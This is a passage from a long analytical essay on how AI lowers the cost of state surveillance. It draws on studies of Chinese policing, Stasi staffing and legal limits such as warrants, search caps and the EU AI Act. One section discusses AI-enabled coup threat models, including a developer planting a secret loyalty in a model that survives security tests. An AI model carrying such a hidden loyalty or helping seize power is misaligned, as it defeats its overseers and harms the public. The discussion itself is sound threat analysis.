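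For the next stage, which added street cameras, Xu counted political prisoners. The average county had 0.13 a year, and pilot counties had about 0.1 more than others. This is a large relative increase from a tiny base, and across 660 pilot counties it comes to about 60 people a year, though Xu's lists surely miss some prisoners. Pilot counties also had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected, but no detectable shortfall in welfare centres or school pupils.

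The findings fit the theory, but the evidence has limits. The spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first prefectures finished the system. The central ministry praised those prefectures for their work on it, and police forces already good at winning official approval may also have been good at winning money. Xu's checks for earlier trends make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a review of research on digital dictatorships, says the field still needs more comparative and case studies.

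In Xu's data, counties with the new system spent more on security, and those with cameras locked up more of their critics. If better tools only made surveillance cheaper, we would expect the police to do the same work for less money.

### Buying face recognition after protests

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to measuring whether AI itself suppresses protest. It matches 9,267 reports of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020, including protests, demands and threats, to local police contracts with face recognition companies. One contract, from a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

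Local police in China bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.2 standard deviations. Something else, such as a growing economy, could have caused both, so the researchers also looked only at unrest they could predict from the weather and from same-day unrest elsewhere in the country. The effect was then 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

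To find out whether the purchases worked, they couldn't just count later protests, because the places that bought most were the ones with most unrest. They measured how strongly protest-friendly weather affected unrest in places with different amounts of face recognition. Their basic estimate is

effect of favourable weather = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

where A is the amount of face recognition the police had already bought, in standard deviations above average. One extra standard deviation therefore cuts the effect of the weather by a quarter. When police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras without face recognition did nothing detectable, and neither did face recognition that hospitals, schools and banks had bought. This makes it less likely that the police purchases were just a sign of a modern, well-run local government.

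The estimate of a quarter applies only to unrest that depends on the weather. People who would stay at home because of a thunderstorm are probably easier to deter than people who have just lost their land, so face recognition may be less effective against more determined protests. The basic estimate is also fairly uncertain, though somewhat less so when the researchers account for differences in population.

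Face recognition might reduce unrest because people fear identification and restrain themselves, because the police track suspects and arrest them early, or both. The study by Beraja and colleagues cannot separate these effects, and they are careful not to say that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

They did find that the purchases improved the technology. Within two years of winning a police contract after local unrest, companies had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49%, many of them for commercial customers. The companies were also three times as likely to start exporting. Protests thus led to police spending that helped fund better tools, some of which the police could use against later protests.

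### Protests that happen anyway

Heavy surveillance has not ended protest in China. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, people there and in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities demonstrated against covid restrictions, many holding blank sheets of paper. The government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks.

Thresholds help explain how this could happen. A shocking event gives many people the same reason to go out on the same evening, and each of them can infer that others are angry too. The police then have no small group of organisers to arrest beforehand. Something similar happened on Wikipedia in July 2014, a year after the Snowden disclosures, when the page on Hamas received over a million views during the war in Gaza. Cameras can still help the police find demonstrators afterwards, which may discourage the next protest, but by then the demonstrators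 may have got what they wanted.

Timing matters in Xu's account too. He cites research on Guatemala, where the police could destroy opposition groups that were still organising in secret, but provoked more dissent when they attacked open protests.

The effect of the Golden Shield cameras also faded. By 2017 pilot counties were arresting no more political prisoners than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or people may have learned to hide. These explanations have opposite implications for how well surveillance works, and he can't tell from his data which is right.

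Self-censorship causes a problem for the regime as well. The more people fear the regime, the more they censor themselves, and the less their messages and searches reveal about what they think. Xu argues that dictators therefore have a reason to keep most repression out of sight and publicise only a few cases.

### Before language models

Nearly all of this evidence predates software that can interpret text. East Germany relied on human informers, Penney's data stop in 2014, and the systems Xu studied searched for keywords, identity numbers and faces. Beraja and colleagues studied AI, but their data on purchases and protests end by 2020. Chen and Zhan's surveys are newer, but they concern digital control in general and don't isolate the effect of machines that interpret private conversations.

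Language models will probably let a state find organisers earlier. A camera can recognise someone who has already come to the square, whereas a language model can pick out the person suggesting a meeting to three friends, even if nobody uses a forbidden word, provided the state can get the messages. The figures for the city with ten organisers assume that software recognises every organiser in the records, and language models would bring real police closer to that. This monitoring might also make ordinary people more careful about what they write, but nobody can estimate the size of that effect from a study of Wikipedia readers.

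Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* predicts that AI surveillance will have a large chilling effect. The essay draws on a book by Penney, which argues that surveillance chills people more when it is personal, when it comes from someone with authority, and when they are unsure what will happen to them. AI can combine all three, for instance by sending a named person an immediate warning from the police.

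Most people once thought same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were wrong. Many came to accept them while they were still illegal, and the law changed later. The essay's most interesting argument is that if the police had caught every offence, fewer people would have had the chance to see that the behaviour was harmless. The essay has no new data to support this prediction, and gay men and lesbians did build a movement while the police were raiding their bars. But those raids reached only some bars on some nights, and the police couldn't search everyone's messages to identify those who had stayed at home.

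## The people a surveillance state needs

The police would have needed far more officers to raid every gay bar every night, and those officers would have had to be willing to go. Surveillance has the same problem, because a state must recruit, pay and trust its watchers, and any of them may leak secrets, do the job badly or refuse an order. The need for labour therefore limits a state politically as well as financially, since even a state rich enough to hire more people can't be sure that they will obey.

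### One East German in 57

The Stasi came closer than most secret police forces to watching a whole population by hand. It had 91,015 full-time staff on 31 October 1989, nine days before the Berlin Wall opened, according to Gieseke in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook published by the archive that keeps the Stasi's files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that about 189,000 people also worked as informers, in a country of 16 million. The last column of the table applies the same ratios to a population of 330 million, slightly below that of the United States.

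| | East Germany, 1989 | Share of population | Same share of 330 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 91,015 | 0.57% | 1.88 million |
| Informers | 189,000 | 1.18% | 3.90 million |
| Total | 280,015 | 1.75% | 5.78 million |

At the FBI salary that Bankston and Soltani used, the full-time staff alone would cost $246 billion a year. Transcribing and summarising the phone calls of all 330 million people, at $9.61 per person, would cost about $3.2 billion.

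The comparison makes the machines look more capable than it should, because the Stasi did much more than listen to telephones. It also had many employees who never watched anyone. Gieseke classes only about 51% of the staff as operational, even in a broad sense. In the 1980s, 22% were guards, 15% were political operations officers, and 6.7% did typing. Most of the informers did report on people. Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection, counts 173,000 of them in the units that dealt with suspected enemies at home.

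Even East Germany ran short of people to do the watching. The Stasi's staff grew by 123% between 1968 and 1982, while the department that managed them grew by 406%. In January 1983 Erich Mielke, the minister in charge, ordered the growth to stop. According to Gieseke, he blamed the strained economy, the small generation then reaching working age, and cuts in the money for pay, offices and housing. He also said that a large staff increased security risks. Growth slowed from about 4% a year to under 2%, but it didn't stop until 1987.

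A simple calculation shows why numbers worried him. Suppose each person who knows about a secret programme has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it in any year, whatever the others do. If n people know about it, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>n</sup>

| People who know | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 91,015 | 99.99% |

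No secret service tells all its staff everything, so the last row is an extreme case. Leaks can also do less damage than expected. Some officers defected from the Stasi, yet Western estimates in the 1980s put the Stasi's staff at about 25,000, little more than a quarter of the true number. And in a small team each member probably knows more, so a single leak could expose the whole programme.

### The argument about many hands

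Some writers think AI could remove this limit. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy by using AI that matches the best human experts at skills such as planning, cyber attack and weapons design. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei has a similar worry about existing dictatorships. Applied to surveillance, the argument is that rulers have always needed many people's help, including a large number to watch the population. If AI can do the watching, a smaller group can hold power over more people.

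Hardly anyone disputes that rulers need help. Amodei writes that autocracies are limited by "the need to have humans carry out their orders", and that there are things many people won't do. In Kuo's interview *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei explains that crushing open resistance is risky for a dictatorship because the army may not obey. He considers it cheaper and more effective to prevent resistance through intelligence, surveillance and intimidation. The people who do this work are valuable to a ruler because they reduce how often he has to rely on soldiers who may refuse to shoot.

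East Germany needed its informers' goodwill as well as their time. According to DW, they acted mainly out of political conviction, while money played a minor part and blackmail was rare. About 620,000 people informed for the Stasi over the life of the state, more than three times the number active in 1989, so the Stasi had to keep recruiting. Recruitment would presumably have been harder if the government's supporters had stopped believing in it.

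Software can already replace the typists and most of the people who listened to tapped telephones, and language models can read the letters and reports. Amodei predicts that more powerful systems will list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so, which the Stasi's readers could not do. Such a list would contain many mistakes, but the government would not have to persuade thousands of clerks that compiling it was right.

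Informers are harder to replace. Stasi informers went to meetings and sat in people's kitchens, and occasionally, according to Stasi-Mediathek, they tried to influence someone directly. A state that can read a group's messages may not need an informer in the group, but it still needs one if the members leave their phones at home and meet in the woods. Amodei suggests that powerful AI could also hear private conversations by taking over recording devices, though this would work only where there is a device.

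When an order disgusts a thousand clerks, some will obey, some will resign and one may tell a journalist, and nobody can predict who will do what. AI systems can refuse too, but copies of the same model will mostly respond alike, and the developer can train them to respond differently. Replacing clerks with AI therefore moves the power to refuse from the people who do the work to whoever trains the model. Anthropic used that power when it kept two restrictions on military use, but the Pentagon remained free to find another supplier.

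A ruler who uses software to replace 91,000 people he didn't fully trust has to completely trust the few engineers who build it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a developer could build in a secret loyalty to itself, which might survive security tests and appear only once the system was in use. They describe this as a way to stage a coup, but it should also worry any dictator who buys a system he can't inspect.

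### When the watchers are not enough

The Stasi was almost at its largest when East Germany collapsed. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) finds that the Stasi, despite its enormous powers, failed to predict the revolution adequately or to suppress it. Its officers shared the Party's ideological biases and gave the leadership a distorted picture of society, which encouraged the leaders to resist reform. Even during the revolution, the Stasi believed that presenting Party policy more vigorously could resolve the discontent.

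A language model might have been better at summarising what people were saying, because it would have had no promotion at stake. But officials would still have chosen the questions, and could have had the model retrained if they disliked the answers.

Better information wouldn't have been enough either. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and soldiers posted in the city let them pass. The leadership knew where the crowd was, but it needed people prepared to use force against it, as does any government that lets a protest grow so large. Surveillance can stop a movement that depends on a few organisers, as the effects on protest in China suggest, but someone still has to make the arrests.

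This is why Amodei lists autonomous weapons beside surveillance among the dangers. A large enough force of armed drones could replace soldiers, as software replaces listeners. His main fear is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run such a force without anyone else's cooperation. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he adds that trained people are more likely than an automated army to object to unlawful orders. Armies already use drones in Ukraine, though he notes that these are not yet fully autonomous. No government today can police a country with them.

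He also raises the possibility that surveillance and propaganda could be enough to take over a country without weapons. That seems unlikely where many people are already willing to risk arrest, but more plausible where most obey out of habit and the government only has to deal with a few exceptions.

Surveillance can also strengthen coercion without replacing any soldiers, because a ruler can use it to monitor them. An officer who intends to refuse an order will usually want to know whether others would join him, which means he has to ask them. China has about 2 million uniformed police. Transcribing and summarising their phone calls would cost $9.61 per officer per year, or some $19 million in total, and a government can make its own employees use phones that it controls. Officers who expect to be caught discussing disobedience may never learn how many colleagues agree with them. Using machines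 to keep people in line might therefore give a ruler much of the same benefit as replacing them, which is the case the argument about many hands usually considers.

### China's five-person teams

China is the obvious test case, since it has bought far more surveillance technology than East Germany ever had. Yet Pei (2023) describes its system as above all labour-intensive in *The Sentinel State*, the book behind Kuo's interview. He says in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024) that local officials and informers still do most surveillance tasks, including checking where blacklisted people physically are.

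| | East Germany, 1989 | China, Pei's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Secret police | 91,015 | About 100,000 |
| People per secret police officer | 176 | 14,000 |
| Informers, share of population | 1.2% | 0.7% to 1.1% |

At the Stasi's ratio of secret police to population, China would have 8.4 million secret police. The real gap is smaller than the table shows, because Pei's 100,000 covers only the main domestic agency, while the Stasi's total includes its guards, typists and foreign spies. If we count only the Stasi's political operations officers, there was one for about every 1,200 East Germans, and the gap shrinks from eightyfold to twelvefold.

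Pei attributes the twelvefold saving to organisation rather than to cameras. The Communist Party spreads the work among universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees, and a special party committee at every level of government coordinates it. He thinks the system would be better organised and more economical than its Soviet and East German predecessors even without the technology. China also has nearly as many informers per head as East Germany had, and most of China's are unpaid. Pei puts their number at between 9.8 million and 15.4 million, excluding the more specialised informers who work for the police.

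The need for labour is clearest around politically sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, when local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. Bankston and Soltani's figure for a covert tail is also five agents. Pei estimates that two official blacklists together contain between 7.3 million and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1% of the population. If every police officer in China did nothing else, teams of five could watch 400,000 of the people on these lists, or between 3% and 5%. Pei thinks an economic slump could overwhelm the system if it drove another 1% of the population into protest or other trouble.

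Surveillance cameras also need people to keep them clean, because dirt on the lens stops face recognition from working. Local governments pay about 85% of the cost of domestic security, and many are short of money. The people being watched can also wear masks or leave their phones at home to avoid being tracked.

This is strong evidence that China had not automated its surveillance state by 2024, but weaker evidence about what it could automate now, because Pei worked mainly from local yearbooks, most of them written before language models could read messages cheaply. Yearbooks are also more likely to mention meetings and patrols than secret software, and Pei acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part works. Some of the labour he describes looks replaceable, such as checking that a blacklisted man is at home, which his phone and a camera outside his door can both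 show. Persuading a neighbour to watch him, or getting a university to take responsibility for its students, depends more on the Party's control over people's jobs.

Pei believes that other autocracies will not achieve the same control as China, because they can buy its equipment but not an organisation like the Communist Party. The argument about many hands matters more in these countries than in China, since a dictator with no mass party and few willing informers has the most to gain from software that does their work. Pei would still be right if AI could replace only the typists, but if it could replace most of the neighbours who inform, a regime could reach something like Chinese levels of control without first spending decades organising people.

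### Slow institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason for doubt. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods much more slowly than researchers invent them. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work. On this view, a police force that buys a language model will spend years combining its records, retraining its staff and learning which of the model's answers it can trust.

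Much of the evidence is consistent with slow adoption. American wiretaps became rarer while transcription became cheap, and Chinese prefectures took years to finish the Golden Shield. Writing about jobs, Amodei accepts that adoption is slow, but he thinks this only delays the effects and that new companies will help old institutions catch up. Flock has done roughly what he describes in policing, because a small town can rent Flock's cameras and network without redesigning anything.

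Slow adoption would also protect people less than it protects jobs. An economy changes only when millions of firms do, but a ruler who wants to watch his opponents may need just one agency to change. Surveillance can also remain harmful after it becomes normal. *25 Years of Mass Surveillance is Enough* (Cohn and Schneier, 2026) describes how the American government moved from individual wiretaps to mass collection after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government justified the change by the threat of terrorism, but over 25 years mass surveillance became a routine tool that law enforcement, including immigration enforcement, now depends on.

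### Who gains

If fewer people can run a surveillance system, the gains go to whoever those people answer to. In a democracy that is usually the executive, which controls the police and intelligence agencies. Legislatures and courts depend heavily on insiders to find out what those agencies do, as Congress and the public did with Snowden. Amodei worries that tools which need few operators could bypass the safeguards that stop governments from turning their security forces on their own people. This can weaken courts without removing any of their powers, because fewer cases reach judges when fewer people know that anything happened.

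The effect on the balance of power between central and local government is less predictable. A local official who dislikes an order can delay it or falsely report that he has carried it out, and people far from the capital have often benefited. A central government that can watch the local cameras itself has less need to take his word. In China, though, the Ministry of Public Security runs only one of the two main camera networks, Skynet, which covers cities and is open only to the police. Local party committees are responsible for the other, Sharp Eyes, which reaches into the countryside. Local governments, businesses and housing estates built and paid for much of it. As long as county officials also control the data, better software may increase their power over residents at least as much as it increases Beijing's power over them.

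Rulers can also lose track of their own watchers. Erich Honecker, who led East Germany until October 1989, later claimed that Mielke had told him the Stasi had 35,000 staff. Gieseke finds this implausible, and Honecker had good reason to plead ignorance. But no document has shown how much the Party leadership knew, and the Party's control over Stasi personnel had been weakening for years. A dictator could use a good model to check such a number against the payroll. But unless he runs the system himself, he still relies on whoever does, and that person would also be reading his messages.

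Pei remarks that only insiders pose a plausible threat to Xi Jinping's rule. If so, a leader may care more about reading the messages of a few thousand senior officials than those of the whole population. That never needed AI, since even the Stasi could follow that many people. Cheap surveillance lets a leader also watch everyone below those officials, including the deputies and drivers who used to be too numerous to watch and whose help a plotter would need.

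The companies that build the systems also gain power. Amodei ranks the actors he fears by severity, with the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward because he runs one. He places them last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so most of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or very suspicious. His ranking covers AI in general. For surveillance alone, companies arguably belong higher, because they already hold much of the data and don't need to seize anything. A single setting in Flock's system opened Mountain View's cameras to agencies across California without the city's knowledge.

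Amodei's remedy is partly to deny advanced chips to China and supply AI to the intelligence and defence agencies of democracies. He also wants strict limits on what democracies do at home. His company, Anthropic, sells to those agencies and competes with Chinese companies. These interests don't make him wrong, but they are relevant when judging his ranking of the dangers, which puts democracies second.

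### Watching the state

Everyone else can buy the same tools. Suppose 20,000 local councils each hold 50 hours of recorded public meetings a year. Transcribing them all by hand would cost $119 million at Rev's price, far beyond any newspaper's budget. Microsoft's system would do it for $100,000, and a language model could then search the transcripts for every council that had discussed buying plate readers. Journalists can search a large leak in days, and a defence lawyer can use software to go through months of jail recordings that nobody in the office had time to hear. Officials are also far less numerous than citizens, so in principle they are cheaper to watch.

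Being able to read records cheaply only helps someone who has them. The state can order a company to hand over its records, buy them from a broker or collect its own. A journalist has to ask, and the agency under investigation often decides what to release. In 1989, the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold from reporters the rap sheet it had compiled on Charles Medico. AI increases the state's advantage, because the side with more data gets more out of the same model. Amodei makes a related point about future dictatorships, where the people would have no comparably powerful AI to defend themselves.

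Automated surveillance can leave records that help its critics. A detective who follows someone on a whim may leave no trace, but a database can log every search, with the officer's name and the reason given. Such logs revealed the immigration searches in Columbus and showed a judge that a deputy had looked up Melisa Kyle's car before he had seen any offence. A court that could search all the logs by machine might find abuses that no human auditor would have noticed. But someone would have to keep the logs and hand them over, and officers would have to give honest reasons. The deputy entered two reasons, and one of them, "investigation", could describe almost anything.

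## Rules that could replace the lost cost

The deputy was able to look up Melisa Kyle's car despite the search log, because he only had to type in a reason. Expense used to prevent many such searches, and Surden suggested that lawmakers could replace it with legal limits where it had protected something worth keeping. Those limits would have to restrain agencies that can afford to search for everyone, even after prices fall another tenfold. They would also be hard to enforce when the agencies and their overseers answer to the same president or minister.

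### Deliberate inefficiency

In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), Hartzog, Conti and colleagues propose a general principle for such limits. They divide law enforcement into surveillance, analysis (which includes deciding who is guilty) and action, and argue that a government that automates one of these should preserve or add a proportionate amount of inefficiency in the others.

Their reason is that legislators wrote many laws expecting the police to enforce them only some of the time. In an earlier experiment, the researchers found that a system measuring a car's speed continuously could give a typical driver over 500 tickets in an hour-long commute. The same route never had more than two police cars on it, and often had none.

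Hartzog and colleagues name three sources of inefficiency. The first is people who have to make decisions during the process. The second is countermeasures, such as masks and encryption, which they think the law should sometimes explicitly allow. The third is governors, their term for rules or technical restrictions that stop a system from doing everything it could. The requirement that police get a wiretap order is a governor, because the law, not the telephone equipment, limits how many calls they hear.

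"Proportionate" is hard to define here. Machines can transcribe and summarise telephone calls for less than a thousandth of what human transcription costs, but nobody would want trials to take a thousand times longer to compensate. Human discretion can also be unfair, since an officer who lets some speeding drivers go is choosing which ones. The principle is more useful for deciding where a person must still give permission or where the number of searches must stay small, two limits that don't weaken just because software gets cheaper.

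### Keeping less data

A retention limit requires anyone who holds data to delete it after a fixed time. It restricts searches of the past but not live surveillance. In 2023 Google announced that it would cut the default retention period for Location History from 18 months to three, according to EPIC's *Google’s Location Data Policy Update*. At 720 location points a day, that reduces a full record from about 394,000 points to 66,000.

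Short retention limits also destroy useful evidence. The police in *Chatrie* applied for their warrant 25 days after the robbery. The location records they sought would still have existed under a three-month limit, or if kept for 45 days, as Baltimore's contractor kept its aerial photographs. They would have been deleted under the 21-day limit that Norfolk applies to its license plate records.

Agencies or companies bound by a retention law can break it by doing nothing, since data remain until someone deletes them. An inspector who answers to the executive may prefer not to check. Falling storage prices also remove the practical reason to delete. Storing 30 days of frames from 100 million cameras would cost about $620 million a year, and a tenfold fall in price would reduce that to $62 million. The retention limit would also have to cover whatever software had extracted from the data. Deleting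 the frames would protect few people if the state kept the text descriptions, or a list of likely protest organisers that a model had compiled from them.

Google went further in July 2025 and began storing Location History on users' phones instead of its own servers. It told the Supreme Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for those records. To find out who was near the credit union, the police would now have to search the phones themselves, but they can't tell which phones to search until they know who was there. They can still get a warrant for the phone of someone they already suspect. On-device storage therefore prevents the police from searching everyone's records to find a suspect, and cheaper AI wouldn't change that. Tech Newsday's *Google dumps location data to reduce “geofence warrant”s* notes that Apple, which doesn't store such data, reported only 13 geofence warrants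 in the first half of 2022. Google received 11,554 in 2020.

End-to-end encryption protects messages in a similar way. When the messaging service Signal received a grand jury subpoena in October, it could provide only the dates the user created the account and last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

But no law required Google to move the records, so Google can move them back. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Location Data Move Will Reshape Geofence Warrant Use* (2023) points out that Google's terms also allow it to collect locations from searches and other apps. The Record reports that other companies have not changed their practices. A government could also order companies to keep central records, as the European Union did with communications records until its highest court struck down the directive in 2014.

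### Permission for each search

The FBI's searches of Section 702 data show that rules can reduce surveillance even as it gets cheaper. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the Bureau searched the data for Americans 119,383 times in 2022 and 7,413 times in 2025, a 94% drop. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law. However, the 2025 figure was 34% higher than the 2024 figure of 5,518, an increase that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence described as slight.

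FBI staff approve these searches themselves, so the procedures are only as strict as the Bureau's leaders want. In 2026, lawmakers noticed a similar weakness higher up when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist from a mortgage agency, to run the intelligence director's office temporarily. Sledge reports that Democratic support for renewing Section 702 collapsed, though some later returned.

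In November, more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to require a warrant or other court order before agents search for an American's private messages. An FBI director can't dismiss a judge who refuses to issue one. But the judge usually hears only the agents' side. The requirement also would not protect foreigners, including the estimated 349,823 people and groups whom the agencies targeted in 2025.

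Requiring a warrant also adds a cost to each search, and that cost doesn't depend on computers. If an application took four hours of an agent's time, it would cost $200 at Bankston and Soltani's rate. Applying for warrants on 1,000 people would then cost $200,000, and on all 340 million Americans $68 billion, however cheap the searches themselves became.

Language models could also lower this cost by drafting applications. If an agent needed only 15 minutes to check each draft, the $68 billion would fall to about $4 billion. The main limit would then be judges' time. At 20 minutes an application, it would take about 57,000 judges working full time to consider one for every American. Agents would never apply for everyone, but they might apply for ten times as many people as before, and busy judges might give each application less attention.

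A cap on the number of searches would not have this weakness. When money was the limit, the share of the population an agency could watch depended on its budget and the cost per person. If the law lets it search for only K people a year in a population of N, then

share of people searched = min(1, K / N)

A cap on the number of people police may look up limits surveillance regardless of what each search costs. A force allowed to look up 2,000 people in a city of a million can cover 0.2% of them, so it has to choose which searches matter most, as it did when each search was expensive. The cap must count the people a search covers rather than the number of queries, because otherwise a request to rank the whole city by likelihood of organising a protest would count as only one of the 2,000.

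The cap's size would be arbitrary, and a cap set in a quiet year could prevent an urgent search after a bombing. If a minister can lift the cap by declaring an emergency, it doesn't protect against that minister. A legislature could approve extra searches for a limited time and require the system's operator to block any beyond that, but this would work only if the operator didn't answer to the minister either. A cap also wouldn't stop a force from using its 2,000 searches on the mayor's opponents, so warrants would still be necessary.

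### Bans on buying data

Warrants and caps achieve little if an agency can buy the same information. In August 2026 a group of organisations urged two Senate committees to close this gap by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. Their letter, EPIC's *Close the Commercial Data Broker Loophole* (2026), followed reports that immigration authorities had a multi-year contract for CLEAR, a commercial platform that can combine personal information about millions of people.

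That bill would ban law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain kinds of personal data. CPPA's *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data* (2026) reports that members of both parties introduced it in 2021 and that Montana was the first state to pass a version. A narrower measure, an amendment by Representative Adriano Espaillat, would stop four federal agencies from spending public money on the data of people living or travelling in the United States (Office of Rep. Adriano Espaillat's *Espaillat, Lofgren, and Wyden Lead Congressional Efforts to Close Data Broker Loophole* (2026)). The broadest bill would tighten the rules on searching, buying and using data while renewing Section 702 until April 2030, according to ModernAction's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*.

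| Measure | Whom it would bind | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Law enforcement and intelligence agencies | Passed the House 219–199 in April 2024, then stalled in the Senate |
| Espaillat amendment | FBI, Drug Enforcement Administration, Marshals, firearms bureau | Adopted by a House committee in May 2026 |
| Government Surveillance Reform Act | Federal agencies | In a Senate committee, no vote scheduled |
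| Montana's SB 282 | Montana's government | Passed in 2025 |

In November, civil society groups were still asking Congress to close the gap. Gizmodo's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Mass Surveillance Amid Pentagon’s Fight With Anthropic* said early in the year that Senator Ron Wyden's bill had little chance until Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency. Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, but the president can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

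The Espaillat amendment would leave out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the immigration authorities whose contract prompted the August letter. Any ban would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors can't easily find forbidden purchases that agencies haven't recorded. The Brennan Center (2026) cites a warning from a working group commissioned by the intelligence director's office that nobody in the intelligence community knows precisely what the community has bought or how it uses those purchases.

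Lower prices would not make a ban any less binding, but they would make it more tempting to find a way round it. A company could keep the data, run a language model over them and sell the police only the answers. A well-drafted law would therefore cover subscriptions and conclusions as well as files. (Contract terms like Anthropic's can restrict the analysis too, though only until the agency finds another supplier.)

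### Live face recognition in Europe

The EU's AI Act restricts analysis directly. As Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, it bans the police from using faces, voices or other physical characteristics to identify people in public places in real time without their active participation. The ban still applies if the police add a short delay, or if the place is a private building open to the public.

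The Act has three exceptions. Police may search for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also look for a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. The police must then assess the effects on people's rights and register the system. For each use, they need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can begin first and apply within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Dostupný advokát's *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice* describes an early decision in which the authority considered how tightly the police had limited the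 area and time, and whether a less invasive method would do.

The two-person check is an example of deliberate inefficiency. At London's false alarm rate, a system watching 100 million cameras might produce 260,000 false alerts a day. If two people each spent five minutes on every alert, the work would require about 7,900 people working 2,000 hours a year each, and would cost $790 million a year at an agent's hourly pay. Cheaper models would not reduce that cost, although more accurate ones would.

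The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to myctrl.tools' *Real-time Remote Biometric ID Prohibited*. Searches of recorded footage fall under the Act's looser rules for "high-risk" systems. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed those rules for AI in law enforcement, among other fields (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

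The EU limits live recognition more strictly than retrospective searches of footage, although live recognition is the less novel power. Police use live cameras with a watchlist, like those in Croydon, to look for people they already want. An archive they can search later gives officials more power over people nobody suspected at the time. The EU had reasons to treat live recognition as the greater danger, because people who feel watched may stay away from a demonstration, and an error can lead to an arrest within minutes.

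The AI Act, too, is vulnerable to control by the executive. Its text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, allows an "independent administrative authority" in place of a court, and a government that appoints the authority's members may find ways to influence them. Verfassungsblog warns that the exceptions could legitimise identifying people whom the police have "targeted" but who are not formally suspects. The Act also doesn't cover national security. But governments can adopt stricter rules than the Act requires, and EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* encourages campaigners to push for them.

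### Checking the searchers

Oversight is the one remedy that falling prices could strengthen. ASU College of Law's *A New Frontier* (2014) notes that auditors can analyse search logs with the same techniques that agencies use to watch people. Agencies elsewhere in California made about 600,000 unauthorised searches that included Mountain View's cameras. Reviewing each one for a minute would take a person 10,000 hours and cost $500,000 at an agent's pay. For about $60, or $6 after a tenfold fall in price, GPT-5 nano could sort the searches by the officer's stated reason. It could also flag officers who kept looking up the same woman or searched mostly at night.

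The agency must log every search automatically and send a copy somewhere its managers can't alter it, such as a court. Otherwise an executive that controls both the agency and the auditor can edit the log, narrow the audit or replace the auditor. When an officer asks a language model a broad question, a log of what the officer typed is less informative, so the log must also list the people whose records the model used.

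Notice lets the people who were searched do some of the checking. Federal law already requires the authorities to tell the people named in a wiretap order about it afterwards, though a judge can postpone this. Extending the requirement to database searches would help people who, like the plaintiffs in *Laird*, want to sue but can't show that surveillance has harmed them. A letter from the police would at least prove that the search had happened. Sending it costs almost nothing, so an agency couldn't plausibly object to the expense, but it could delay the letter for years by claiming that the investigation was continuing.

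### Crimes that limits would leave unsolved

All these restrictions could let some offenders escape. The police in *Chatrie* had no suspect until Google gave them location records. Nobody knows how often geofence warrants succeed, but some victims would be worse off if the police could not use them.

There is better evidence for DNA databases. Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021) studied Denmark's 2005 decision to add many more offenders to its database. They found that being in the database reduced reoffending in the following year by up to 42%, and that a 1% increase in the chance of detection reduced crime by more than 2%. This suggests that a state could prevent more crime by catching more offenders, and perhaps punish them less harshly. But the study covered people who had already faced charges, so the result may not hold for a database of everyone.

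Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019) reviewed 40 years of research on closed-circuit television and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and larger when staff actively watched the screens. AI could do that watching, so the old results may understate what cameras could achieve now.

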